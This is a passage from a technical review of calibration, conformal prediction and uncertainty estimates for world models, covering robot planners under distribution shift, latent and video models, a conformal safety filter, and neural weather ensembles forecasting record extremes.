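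The group used the same allowance in its 2025 planner for cars and pedestrians. It shrinks to zero as the margin settles, so most of the final 99.8% comes from the strict calibration level. Coverage was also very sensitive to r, since a margin only 6% larger than the one calibrated once restored it.

Without a margin, 74% of runs were unsafe, but every margin in the table prevented all violations. Even a margin that was slightly too small kept the runs safe, because the controller assumes that the error points straight at the obstacle, while the simulated disturbance mostly rotates the robot's motion.

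The shift mattered much less in a pendulum test, where the model was a polynomial fitted to data. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues again used 200 calibration runs per episode and a 90% target. Calibrating once gave 98% coverage on 100 test runs, and the three margins differed by about 0.2%.

In a quadcopter simulation with 300 calibration runs per episode, ignoring the shift made the margin too large. A wide margin made the quadcopter brake sharply near obstacles, which its simplified physics model predicted poorly. Calibrating under that behaviour gave a margin of 0.671, and the quadcopter got stuck on its way to the goal. Repeated updates reduced the margin until the quadcopter could fly between the obstacles.

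### Vehicles that react to each other

Other road users can also react to a margin by changing their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulates vehicles that cross an open area while avoiding each other. A recurrent network predicts the other vehicles' positions up to one second ahead, and the planner keeps a calibrated distance from each predicted position.

Only one vehicle used the calibrated distances in the two-vehicle test, while all three used them in the three-vehicle test. The one-time calibration used 1,000 runs, collected while every vehicle ignored its prediction errors. The iterative method also used 1,000 runs, collected in four rounds of 250, each under the latest policy. A further variant also retrained the network in every round. The table shows results on 200 new runs under the final policy. A run succeeds if the vehicle under study reaches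 its goal within 30 seconds and there is no collision.

| Method | Two vehicles: misses (target 15%) | Two vehicles: collisions | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: misses (target 10%) | Three vehicles: collisions | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regions | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
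| Recalibrated and retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

The shift changed coverage in opposite directions in the two tests. With two vehicles, the regions calibrated only once were far too large. The calibration runs included many collisions and probably many sudden swerves, which became rarer once one vehicle kept its distance. The oversized regions caused long detours and sometimes deadlock. Recalibrating halved the average deviation from the reference path, from 0.63 to 0.32.

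With three vehicles, coverage fell from the intended 90% to 59.6%. All three had changed how they drove at the same time, and the network had not been trained on the resulting behaviour. Recalibrating brought coverage back to 89%, which is within sampling error of the target. But the success rate stayed about the same, and the average journey time rose from 11.0 to 13.3 seconds. Retraining the network as well as recalibrating raised the success rate to 97%.

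The retrained version took several rounds to become reliable. In its first round with three vehicles, the regions missed 33% of the time for forecasts one step ahead and 94% of the time for forecasts ten steps ahead. By the fourth round, the miss rate averaged 7.1% over all ten steps. These rates are for individual steps, not whole forecasts.

Binny and Dixit prove that the process converges if each change in the regions leads to a smaller change in the next ones. The three-vehicle system may not satisfy this condition. When they continued recalibrating after the fourth round without retraining the network, the regions began to change again. An engineer who stops as soon as two successive regions are similar could therefore wrongly conclude that the process has converged.

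### Separate bounds for different situations

Recalibration requires new runs under each new policy, which could be dangerous to collect on a public road. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, try to use old data instead. Their network predicts a pedestrian's path from the current situation and the car's planned commands, so the prediction can account for how the pedestrian reacts to the plan.

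The method divides the possible inputs into regions and calibrates an error bound separately for each. A new policy may visit different situations within a region, so the method relies on the assumption that the distribution of prediction errors changes only gradually between similar inputs. The assumed rate of change, multiplied by the region's diameter, gives an allowance that is added to the required coverage level. For 90% coverage with an allowance of five percentage points, the bound is calibrated at 95%. If the allowance reaches ten points, the calibration level reaches 100% and the method gives no finite bound.

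Smaller regions reduce the allowance, but each contains less data. There are many inputs because they include nearly every command in the plan. With ten inputs, halving a region's width in every direction splits it into 1,024 smaller regions, each of which needs at least 19 calibration cases at the 95% level.

The plan and the size of the bound still depend on each other, because the plan determines which region applies. Wang and colleagues optimise the plan with the current bounds, look up the bounds for the new plan, and repeat. If the new plan violates its own bounds, the car keeps the last plan that satisfied them.

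In a driving simulator with several pedestrians, the method succeeded in more than 99.5% of runs and had a higher average speed than the methods it was compared with. A high success rate doesn't establish coverage, since the maze robot had no accidents even with coverage of 66.8%. The assumption of gradual change is weakest at crossings, where, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a pedestrian may switch abruptly from waiting to walking. They suggest using a larger rate of change for such regions, but this increases the allowance, so the regions must also be smaller, and each still needs enough recorded encounters with pedestrians.

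## Experiments on image and latent world models

In most of the experiments so far, the models predicted short lists of numbers, such as positions and velocities. Many newer world models instead predict camera images or a latent state, which is a compressed description from which a network can rebuild an image. For these models, engineers first have to decide what an uncertainty set should contain.

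### Sets of images, latent states and outcomes

A 64 × 64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. If engineers split a 5% failure probability equally among them, each number may fall outside its interval only about four times in a million. Calibrating such intervals takes about 246,000 images, or about 4.9 million runs to cover all the images in a 20-step rollout.

Scoring each image by its worst pixel takes only 19 images, but the resulting region is almost useless. If the model often draws the edge of a white shelf one pixel too far left, the error at that edge is nearly the full range from black to white. The single radius is then just as large, so the region contains almost every possible image, including images of the robot touching the shelf.

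A latent state is much smaller than an image, often a few hundred numbers, but no instrument can measure it. Engineers can compare the predicted latent state only with the one that the model's encoder computes from the real image. A conformal region can cover that state 95% of the time and still provide little information about the world. For example, if an encoder gave every image the same latent state, a region with a radius of zero would always cover it. More realistically, an encoder may discard the faint shine of a wet floor, and then no region in latent space can account for it.

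The third option is a set of task outcomes, such as the robot's smallest distance from a shelf during a run. Engineers can read this distance from the predicted images, or train a small network to compute it from the latent state, and check it against a laser measurement. Each run gives one number, so 19 exchangeable runs are enough for a 95% interval. The interval is valid even if the predicted images look wrong, but it covers only this quantity under the policy used for calibration. Several recent experiments use such outcomes to test image models.

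### Latent rollouts that drift back to familiar states

The recurrent state space model (RSSM), which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a common type of latent world model and the core of the Dreamer family of agents. Its latent state combines a memory of past images and actions with a random part. After each action, the model predicts the next latent state. When a new camera image arrives, an encoder uses it to correct that prediction. Other parts of the model reconstruct the image and predict the reward. Dreamer trains its policy on imagined rollouts, in which the model receives no images and so cannot correct its predictions.

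In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks the error of these rollouts. They trained five models on each of four simulated control tasks (a pole on a cart, a running cheetah, a hopper and a walker), using images of 64 × 64 pixels. For each model, they also trained five networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much these networks disagreed at every step.

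They then compared 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar starting states. For each model, they counted the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. An extra decoder computed the body's position from the latent state, and they replayed the same actions in the simulator to find the true position.

In rollouts from familiar starts, the position error grew while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error kept growing. When the model received camera images during the rollout, the error stayed low from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the decoder caused little of the growing error.

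The likely explanation is an attractor effect, in which imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that were common in training. The networks have plenty of data there, so their predictions agree even though the real system is in a different state. The warehouse robot, for example, could be skidding on wet tile while its model predicts a normal drive across dry concrete. Berger and colleagues plotted the latent states in two dimensions and saw this drift on all four tasks, though they describe the evidence as qualitative. On a similar cheetah task, by contrast, an ensemble that predicted physical state variables produced an unstable rollout from an unfamiliar start, and its uncertainty stayed high.

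The imagined rollouts also overestimated reward. A trained policy spends most of its time in states where it does well, so predicted reward often rises as a rollout drifts towards familiar states. An agent trained on such rollouts could learn to choose actions that work only in the rollouts and not in the real environment.

The way the starting states were chosen may explain part of the fall in disagreement, because states picked for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. But this can't explain why disagreement didn't rise as errors grew from familiar starting states.

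The test also measured disagreement only with all five networks predicting from the same latent state at every step, so differences between them could not accumulate. Rolling out each ensemble member separately closed much of the gap between spread and error on the quadruped. That might help here too, unless all the separate rollouts drift to the same familiar states. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the way such models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it.

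The finding matters for agents that use uncertainty to discard bad rollouts. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter and reports better results than earlier methods on driving, control and game benchmarks. The filter can still help if it reacts to the first few steps, when a rollout from an unfamiliar start still shows high disagreement. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes that models hallucinate mostly where training data are sparse, which would also favour checking rollouts as they enter such regions. Neither approach would catch errors that build up from a familiar start.

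In *Certified World Models*, Wang (2026) tries to certify in advance which rollouts can be trusted, and for how long. The certificate applies to equivariant models, in which transforming the input transforms the prediction in a corresponding way. For example, rotating the scene rotates the predicted future. A verifier would need to know that the real system has the same symmetry, which it would lack if, for instance, the floor looked uniform but was slippery on one side.

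### Video models and known odds

A single image often doesn't determine what happens next. For example, a photograph of a die in the air doesn't contain enough detail to determine which face will land on top, so a good video model should produce each face in about a sixth of its videos. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known odds. Each model generated 32 videos per scene from the same image and text prompt, changing only the random seed. A vision-language model then classified the outcome of each video. In a check of 162 videos, it agreed with human labels on 152.

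The test measures the total variation distance between the model's outcomes and the correct odds. Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough readable videos for a significance test. After correction for multiple testing, 28 of the 44 were significantly miscalibrated.

| Scene | Correct odds | Models significantly miscalibrated | Distance from correct odds | Smallest distance the test reliably detects |
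|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a realistic peg board | Binomial, 11 bins | 3 of 5 | 0.27–0.71 | 0.49 |
| Ball on an animated peg board | Binomial, 11 bins | 4 of 5 | 0.20–0.75 | 0.49 |
| Ball at a fork | 1/2 each | 2 of 6 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.24 |
| Person at a T-junction | 1/2 each | 2 of 6 | 0.02–0.50 | 0.24 |
| Die | 1/6 each | 6 of 6 | 0.28–0.83 | 0.26 |
| Suit of a card | 1/4 each | 4 of 4 | 0.50–0.58 | 0.26 |
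| Lottery ball | 1/20 each | 4 of 6 | 0.40–0.95 | 0.22 |
| Roulette colour | 18/37 red, 18/37 black, 1/37 green | 3 of 6 | 0.11–0.47 | 0.12 |
| Double pendulum | 1/2 each | None testable | – | 0.24 |

The models usually erred by producing a few outcomes far too often. Google's Veo 3.1 showed the same face in all 32 dice videos, so an uncertainty set made of every outcome it generated would contain a fair die's result only 17% of the time. No model was best across all scenes. HappyHorse-1.0, for example, split its readable videos evenly at the fork but was the worst of the six models on the lottery.

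The starting image strongly influenced which outcomes the models generated. The dice image showed faces 1 and 5, and several models favoured them. SeeDance-2.0 put face 1 on top in 56% of its videos and face 2 in only 3%. When the prompt asked for face 2, it produced that face in three out of five attempts, so it can generate the rare outcome but doesn't do so often enough when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

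With only 32 videos, the test can miss substantial errors. It can never prove calibration, because a nonsignificant result may only mean there was too little data. For example, Cosmos3-Super's distance of 0.70 from the correct lottery odds wasn't significant. Only seven of its videos were readable, and seven draws can't get closer than 0.65 to a uniform distribution over 20 numbers.

Unreadable videos are another problem. Models bent or broke the double pendulum so often that none had more than three usable videos. Sadeghi and colleagues scored only the readable videos, which is fair if a video's readability doesn't depend on its outcome. In four scenes with many unreadable videos, they also assumed the most favourable outcomes for the missing ones, and every model's overall score was still worse than chance variation would explain. The odds are less certain for the person at the T-junction,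 since real people may prefer one side.

Miscalibration also depended on the guidance scale, which users can change. Video models turn noise into a video step by step. With classifier-free guidance, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step, then exaggerates the difference by an amount set by the guidance scale. Sadeghi and colleagues varied this scale for Cosmos3-Super on the dice scene. The distance from the correct odds was 0.31 at the default scale of 6, 0.51 at 9, and 0.17 at 1. The distance at 1 is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance with that many videos, but a third of the videos at that setting were unreadable, compared with 3% at the default.

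This result comes from one scene and one model, since the other five models don't let users change the scale. But if a sampling setting changes the variety among a model's videos this much, that variety isn't a direct measure of the model's uncertainty about physics. Engineers could tune the scale on held-out outcomes, much as they would fit a variance factor, but they would have to check that the videos stay usable.

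### Failed grasps that the model shows as successes

CaliBench's models respond to text, whereas a planner needs to predict what follows from a particular sequence of motor commands. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions with recordings of real robots and human hands. A world model receives the first camera images and the recorded actions, generates a video, and is scored on how well the video matches what happened. The 335 recordings cover picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the recordings made by human operators, about 40% of the attempts fail.

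Duan and colleagues tested seven models and found that a generated video could reproduce a robot arm's motion accurately but still get the object's motion or the result wrong. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the model shows it lifting the fruit. Good short predictions also didn't reliably lead to good long ones. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in this study, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of one robot's arm but 45.4 for the object it handled.

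WorldOracle has only one real outcome for each action sequence. If a grasp would succeed half the time, a single recording can't show whether the model's probability was right. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy, although a consistent bias towards success would still show up over many attempts.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a bias. The researchers took successful demonstrations in a robot simulator, changed the actions partway through, for instance by loosening the grip, and ran the changed actions to see which ones failed. A released world model predicted a value above 0.5 for 79% of 484 action sequences that failed, on a scale where higher means more likely to succeed. Its values distinguished failures from successes no better than chance.

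An uncertainty set based on a prediction with so little information can't be useful. If half of all attempts fail and the model's output is unrelated to the result, a set with 95% coverage must contain both "success" and "failure" at least 90% of the time.

Training on the verified failures reduced the share of failures with a value above 0.5 to 30%, and to 38% on average over four training runs. It also raised the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure from 50% to 74%. However, the model labelled 38% of successful attempts as failures, up from 31%. On a real robot arm, a model trained further on successes alone predicted success-like images for 27 of 30 failing attempts. Two models that were also trained on verified failures did so for 10 and 12 of 30.

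Being less optimistic isn't enough by itself. On another set of tasks, only 2.5% of failures had a value above 0.5, but the model also labelled 99% of successes as failures.

The kind of failure data also mattered. With equal amounts of data, failures made by altering successful actions gave an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures, compared with 0.014 for failures from running the robot's ordinary policy. Xu and colleagues argue that a model trained on one action in each situation never has to learn what a different action would have done. A verifier has the same difficulty inferring a transition function from one policy's runs. However, the failures in the main simulated test came from the same types of alteration as the training data, and the benefit carried over unevenly to types left out of training.

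### Confidence estimates for generated video

A separate line of work tries to add uncertainty estimates to video models. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network called C3 to a video model that takes robot actions as input. C3 is trained with proper scoring rules to predict, for each small part of the latent video, the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold. A decoder then turns these probabilities into a coloured map over the image. When the model generated a nonexistent carrot in the robot's gripper, the map marked that area as uncertain.

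C3 was tested on 110 recordings from the Bridge robot data set and 83 from the more varied DROID set. On DROID, the stated confidence differed from the observed accuracy by 7 percentage points on average. In a further 50 recordings with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, objects or grippers, the gap was about 10 points. This is useful evidence of calibration under mild shift, but the theoretical argument holds only if the data resemble the training data and training finds the best possible solution.

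C3 provides calibration but not coverage. Its calibration gaps are averages over many small parts of the video, most of which have small errors. Its confidence values correlated weakly with the actual error, at −0.37 for the best version on Bridge and −0.15 on DROID (−1 would be perfect). These values also can't be combined into a statement about the whole image, just as coverage at each step doesn't determine joint coverage. Because the error threshold applies to latent values, a verifier can't convert it into centimetres of clearance.

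S-QUBED, a method for text-to-video models, gives one uncertainty score for each prompt. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, have a language model write ten versions of the prompt with more detail, then generate ten videos from each. Variety among the detailed prompts counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and variety among videos from the same detailed prompt counts as epistemic. The total uncertainty is their sum. This sum is the entropy of the detailed prompt and the video together, but the paper treats it as the entropy of the video alone, which is wrong when different detailed prompts can lead to the same video.

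The split also fails for random events. A model that generated all six faces of a die equally often would appear to lack knowledge, while one that always generated the same face would appear certain. In the paper, "calibration" means a rank correlation between the uncertainty score and the similarity of the generated videos to a real one. That correlation was clear on one data set but not significant at the usual 5% level on the other. S-QUBED can therefore help rank prompts by difficulty, but it doesn't provide calibrated probabilities or coverage, and it doesn't account for robot actions.

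In *Learning to Be Uncertain*, Wan, Gan and Zhan (2026) pretrain an ensemble world model on videos without recorded actions to predict frames at randomly chosen future times. A term in the training loss makes the predicted variance grow with the prediction horizon. After further training for control, the model outperformed earlier methods on three groups of simulated tasks.

The paper calls this uncertainty "horizon-calibrated", but a variance can grow with the horizon and still be ten times too small throughout. Sometimes the variance shouldn't grow at all, as when a spinning object comes to rest and becomes easy to predict. Forcing the variance to grow could prevent the false confidence that Berger and colleagues found in long rollouts, but the variance would then partly reflect elapsed time instead of the model's error. The method has no coverage guarantee, and better control doesn't show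 that the variance is calibrated.

### A safety filter with a conformal threshold

A safety filter lets a robot's ordinary policy act until it is about to do something dangerous, then takes over. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy) builds such a filter, UNISafe, on a latent world model. For each latent state, UNISafe learns how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. It takes over when the robot would come too close to failure from the predicted next state.

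An ordinary latent filter fails if the model predicts a safe outcome for an unfamiliar action. In a simple car simulation, the model had no data on one forbidden area. When the car entered that area in a predicted trajectory, the next image showed it somewhere safe, which resembles the drift in *Biased Dreams*. UNISafe therefore also treats a step as a failure if an ensemble's disagreement about it exceeds a threshold ε.

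Conformal prediction sets ε in three steps:

1. Record the disagreement at every step of N held-out trajectories.
2. For each trajectory, find the level that all but a small share of its steps stay below, for example 95% of them.
3. Sort these N levels and choose ε as in split conformal prediction.

If the third step also uses a 95% level, then with at least 95% probability, at least 95% of the steps in a new trajectory from the same distribution stay below ε. This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar cases. It would hold even if the "disagreement" were a random number.

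UNISafe's conformal guarantee does not ensure that most alarms come from unfamiliar steps. Suppose 5% of familiar steps exceed the threshold ε, 1% of all steps are unfamiliar, and every unfamiliar step exceeds ε. Only about 17% of alarms then come from unfamiliar steps. The guarantee applies only to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it limits how often familiar inputs raise false alarms but not how often unfamiliar inputs are missed.

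The filter still reduced failures in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The results over 1,000 random starts were as follows.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with total ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

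The standard version measures only epistemic uncertainty. The version in the last row also reacts to randomness in the system, which made it slightly safer but much less likely to finish. Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, UNISafe again had fewer failures than the filter without uncertainty.

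A failure rate of 20% is far from a safety guarantee, and Seo and colleagues do not claim one for the filter as a whole. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and encounters no unknown disturbances, and they warn that the model can be wrong even about familiar situations.

UNISafe avoids one of the problems reported in *Biased Dreams* because its safety value depends on the worst step of an imagined rollout. A brief rise in disagreement counts even if the rollout later drifts back to familiar states. But when errors build up from a familiar start, disagreement may never cross ε. As the real robot moves, new camera images correct the latent state, which limits the error at each decision. However, the filter learned its safety values from imagined rollouts without this correction.

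## The record of neural weather models in daily use

Neural networks now forecast the world's weather several times a day, and anyone can compare each forecast with what happened. These networks are world models without an action input. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead and use rollouts to forecast further.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) announced on 1 July 2025 that its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, had gone into operation alongside its physics-based ensemble. Version 2 replaced the first version on 12 May 2026. According to its model card, ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the system makes 51 global forecasts four times a day. Each forecast is a rollout of 60 six-hour steps, reaching 15 days ahead.

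### Where the spread comes from

Google DeepMind's GenCast uses diffusion. At every forecast step, it starts from random noise and refines it over many passes through the network into one plausible next state of the atmosphere, so different noise produces a different forecast.

AIFS ENS needs only one pass per step. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe the method behind it. A small network turns fresh random numbers into adjustments to the main network's layers, so two runs from the same state diverge. In the higher-resolution version, training runs the network twice from one past state and compares the two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, with the actual outcome y. The loss is a version of the CRPS, and for two forecasts it is almost exactly

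½ ( |x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂| ).

This is zero if y lies between the forecasts, and otherwise the distance from y to the nearer one. The average loss is lowest when the spread is right, because y falls outside the pair too often if the spread is too small, and both forecasts often land far from y on the same side if it is too large. The actual loss multiplies the last term by 0.975, because otherwise the loss would be zero whenever one forecast was exactly right, whatever the value of the other. Training also covers rollouts of up to 12 steps, or three days.

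ECMWF reports that CRPS training gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion in its tests, and that Google DeepMind has also adopted CRPS training in the method behind WeatherNext 2. Version 2 of AIFS ENS uses a newer, multi-scale loss. Spread also comes from the starting states. According to ECMWF's user guide, *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, 50 of the members start from slightly different estimates of the current weather.

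This spread differs from the disagreement between separately trained networks. Lang and colleagues note that earlier weather ensembles of networks trained on squared error tended to have too little spread. The quadruped's ensemble had the same problem. Training on the CRPS sets the size of the spread directly, but only for weather like that in the training data, because the loss does not make the spread grow in unfamiliar conditions.

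### Spread and error by lead time

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. The comparison was ECMWF's physics ensemble, both raw and after a standard statistical correction fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

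The raw physics ensemble was overconfident. Its spread was 65% to 70% of its error at short lead times and about 88% at five days, and the actual temperature was above all its members far more often than below them all. The rank histograms of both neural ensembles suggested good calibration, although GenCast's spread was slightly too small in the situations where it was largest. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble's CRPS by 25%, GenCast by 17% and the corrected physics ensemble by 14%.

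Calibration is better for some variables than for others. Lang and colleagues tested their model on forecasts from February to September 2024, and it beat the physics ensemble by 5% to 20% on most measures of the upper air. But outside the tropics, its spread was larger than its error for some variables, including the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, for which the physics ensemble had a better match between spread and error. They suspect the excess spread came from the starting states, because ECMWF had enlarged the differences between them to suit the physics model's larger errors.

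Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that operational neural forecasts typically reduced medium-range error by 5% to 15%. The neural forecasts placed tropical cyclones more accurately but made them too weak. ECMWF's advisory committee also noted a small drop in skill over 12 months, which also occurred in other neural forecasts. Haiden (2026) shows in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* that the temperature spread of AIFS ENS followed its error more closely than the physics ensemble's did five days ahead. That comparison averages over large areas, so it could hide places where the spread is too small. AIFS ENS typically made 10% to 20% fewer large temperature errors in winter outside the tropics, but it was not always better over Europe.

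These evaluations provide evidence of calibration and accuracy, but none of them measures the joint coverage of a region over a 60-step forecast, which a verifier would need.

### Forecasting records

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of distribution shift, because the local training data contain nothing as extreme. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a record whenever a grid cell passed its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020. They tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, three neural models that issue a single forecast instead of an ensemble.

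In ordinary weather these models mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. In record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The neural models predicted too few records and made them too mild, and they underestimated records by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and they expect neural ensembles to have a similar problem.

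Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that a perfect forecast could show the same pattern. A network trained on squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, and extreme days are mostly days when the outcome was above that average. Suppose the predictable part of a temperature anomaly has a standard deviation of 3°C and the unpredictable part 1.5°C, both normally distributed. The ideal forecast then averages 8°C above normal on days that turn out 10°C above normal, and 12°C on days that turn out 15°C above. The average shortfall is a fifth of the anomaly at any size, and the forecasts have no upper limit.

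They also reran the 2020 comparison and found that the ranking for temperature depended on which data set counted as the truth. The neural models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather they were trained on, while HRES had smaller errors when judged against its own starting states. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either data set, so the choice of data set is less likely to explain the neural models' weakness in forecasting wind.

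Ensembles can be tested more fairly, by checking whether they give records the right probability. The table shows Wessel and colleagues' results for heat records in 2022, judged against the starting states of HRES. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The first two columns are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers lead times from 12 hours to five days.

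| Ensemble | Brier score, improvement on raw physics | Records forecast per record observed | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 1.05 | 11–21% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| Physics, raw | – | 0.68 | 39–45% |

The neural ensembles forecast slightly too many heat records here, while the raw physics ensemble forecast about a third too few. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 physics members predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while GenCast gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as the neural ensembles, but it forecast 39% too many.

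The last column does not directly measure coverage. A reliable ensemble of 50 members should have about 2% of all outcomes above its highest member, but the share should be higher among records, because days selected by their outcome include a larger proportion of surprises.

The results are less clear far beyond the old records. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured how far values exceeded the record in units of the local year-to-year variation in monthly extremes. They tested four neural ensembles, including a small version of GenCast, with ERA5 as the truth. In two-day forecasts of heat two units beyond the record, two of the ensembles forecast only 64% and 68% as many cases as occurred, the other two forecast 2.2 and 2.5 times as many, and the physics ensemble forecast 8.3 times as many. Only 28 such cases occurred, each a single grid cell at a single time, and several may belong to the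 same heatwave. In ten-day forecasts of wind at this margin, WeatherNext 2 forecast 5.3 times as many cases as occurred.

All four ensembles still scored better than the physics ensemble on heat records, but for WeatherNext 2 about 99% of the gain at the record threshold came from cases where no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms but was no better when record heat occurred. On the 28 most extreme cases, its CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. For cold records, most of the gain instead came from the extreme days. A verifier cares mostly about days when the danger is real, and for extreme heat there is little evidence from those days.

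### What counts as the truth, and as unfamiliar

Most of these tests compare forecasts with data that come partly from a physics model, which fills the gaps between observations. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states of HRES, but only 317,268 were in both. They therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The neural ensembles again beat the physics ensemble, but 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every neural member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses are expected, because a station measures one spot and a grid cell covers an area more than 20 km across. But a robot also has to avoid the actual shelf, not the average position of nearby shelves, so the station figures may be the better guide for robots.

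Weather that breaks a local record may not be very new to a model trained on the whole globe because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, its training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere. The same would be true of the warehouse robot if it encountered wet tile in a new aisle after training on wet tile in others.

ECMWF's upgrade of its physics model caused a clearer case of shift. The physics model supplies the starting states for AIFS ENS, and when engineers tried version 1 on states from the new physics model, its forecasts got worse. ECMWF therefore fine-tuned version 2 on experimental data from the new model and switched both systems over on the same day. This worked because the engineers had planned the change themselves and could test it in advance, whereas the wear on a robot's tyre is unplanned.

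### Conformal intervals for weather and physics models

The spread of an operational ensemble has no coverage guarantee, and researchers have tried to add one with conformal prediction. In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024) apply the method to neural weather models and to surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for slow physical simulations. They treat each forecast as one data point and calibrate a separate interval for every variable at every place and time step, for outputs of more than 20 million numbers.

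They report that the intervals achieved their guaranteed coverage when averaged over all these cells, even in physical settings the network had not trained on. This is possible because the calibration data came from the new setting. A later change, such as a warming climate, could still reduce coverage.

The guarantee holds for each cell separately, not for all cells jointly. With 95% intervals and 20 million outputs, a forecast can have up to a million values outside their intervals on average, and they could all be in the path of one storm.

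*Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that offers joint coverage without needing true outcomes. Its nonconformity score measures how far a prediction violates the known equations of the system. The joint version uses the largest scaled violation anywhere in the simulation. In their tests, coverage reached the guaranteed level for individual cells and came close to the target for joint coverage.

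But these regions cover the prediction's violation of the wave equation, not the true state. A network that always predicted a still surface would satisfy the equation exactly and pass with a radius of zero, however large the real waves were. The method can help decide which predictions to reject and rerun in the slow simulator, but a verifier can't use it to determine how far a prediction is from what will happen.

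### Why an agent's world model is a harder case

The most important difference is that a forecaster doesn't act on the weather. A storm follows the same path whatever the forecast, so there is no policy-induced distribution shift, and no planner searches for forecasts that look good because of the model's errors. Because the networks have no action input, years of good forecasts also provide no evidence about whether a network can predict the effects of an agent's actions.

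Weather models also have far more data than most robots. AIFS ENS trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, about 64,000 global snapshots at six-hour intervals, each with more than half a million grid points. The same physics applies everywhere on the globe, and the seasons return every year. An agent in a new building may have only a few hours of data, all collected under its old policy.

Even so, the record of any one version is short. By early December 2026, version 2 of AIFS ENS had been running for less than seven months, enough time for 13 non-overlapping 15-day forecasts. Because weather in distant regions is partly independent, the same period provides many more tests of local forecasts, but few more of the global forecast as a whole.

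Forecasters also get new observations every few hours, and each new run starts from a corrected state. A robot's sensors provide data much more often, but only about the results of actions the robot takes. If a weather forecast misses, ECMWF can record the error and improve the next version, but a verifier has to approve a plan before any outcome is known, and a single miss may lead to a collision that the verifier was supposed to rule out.
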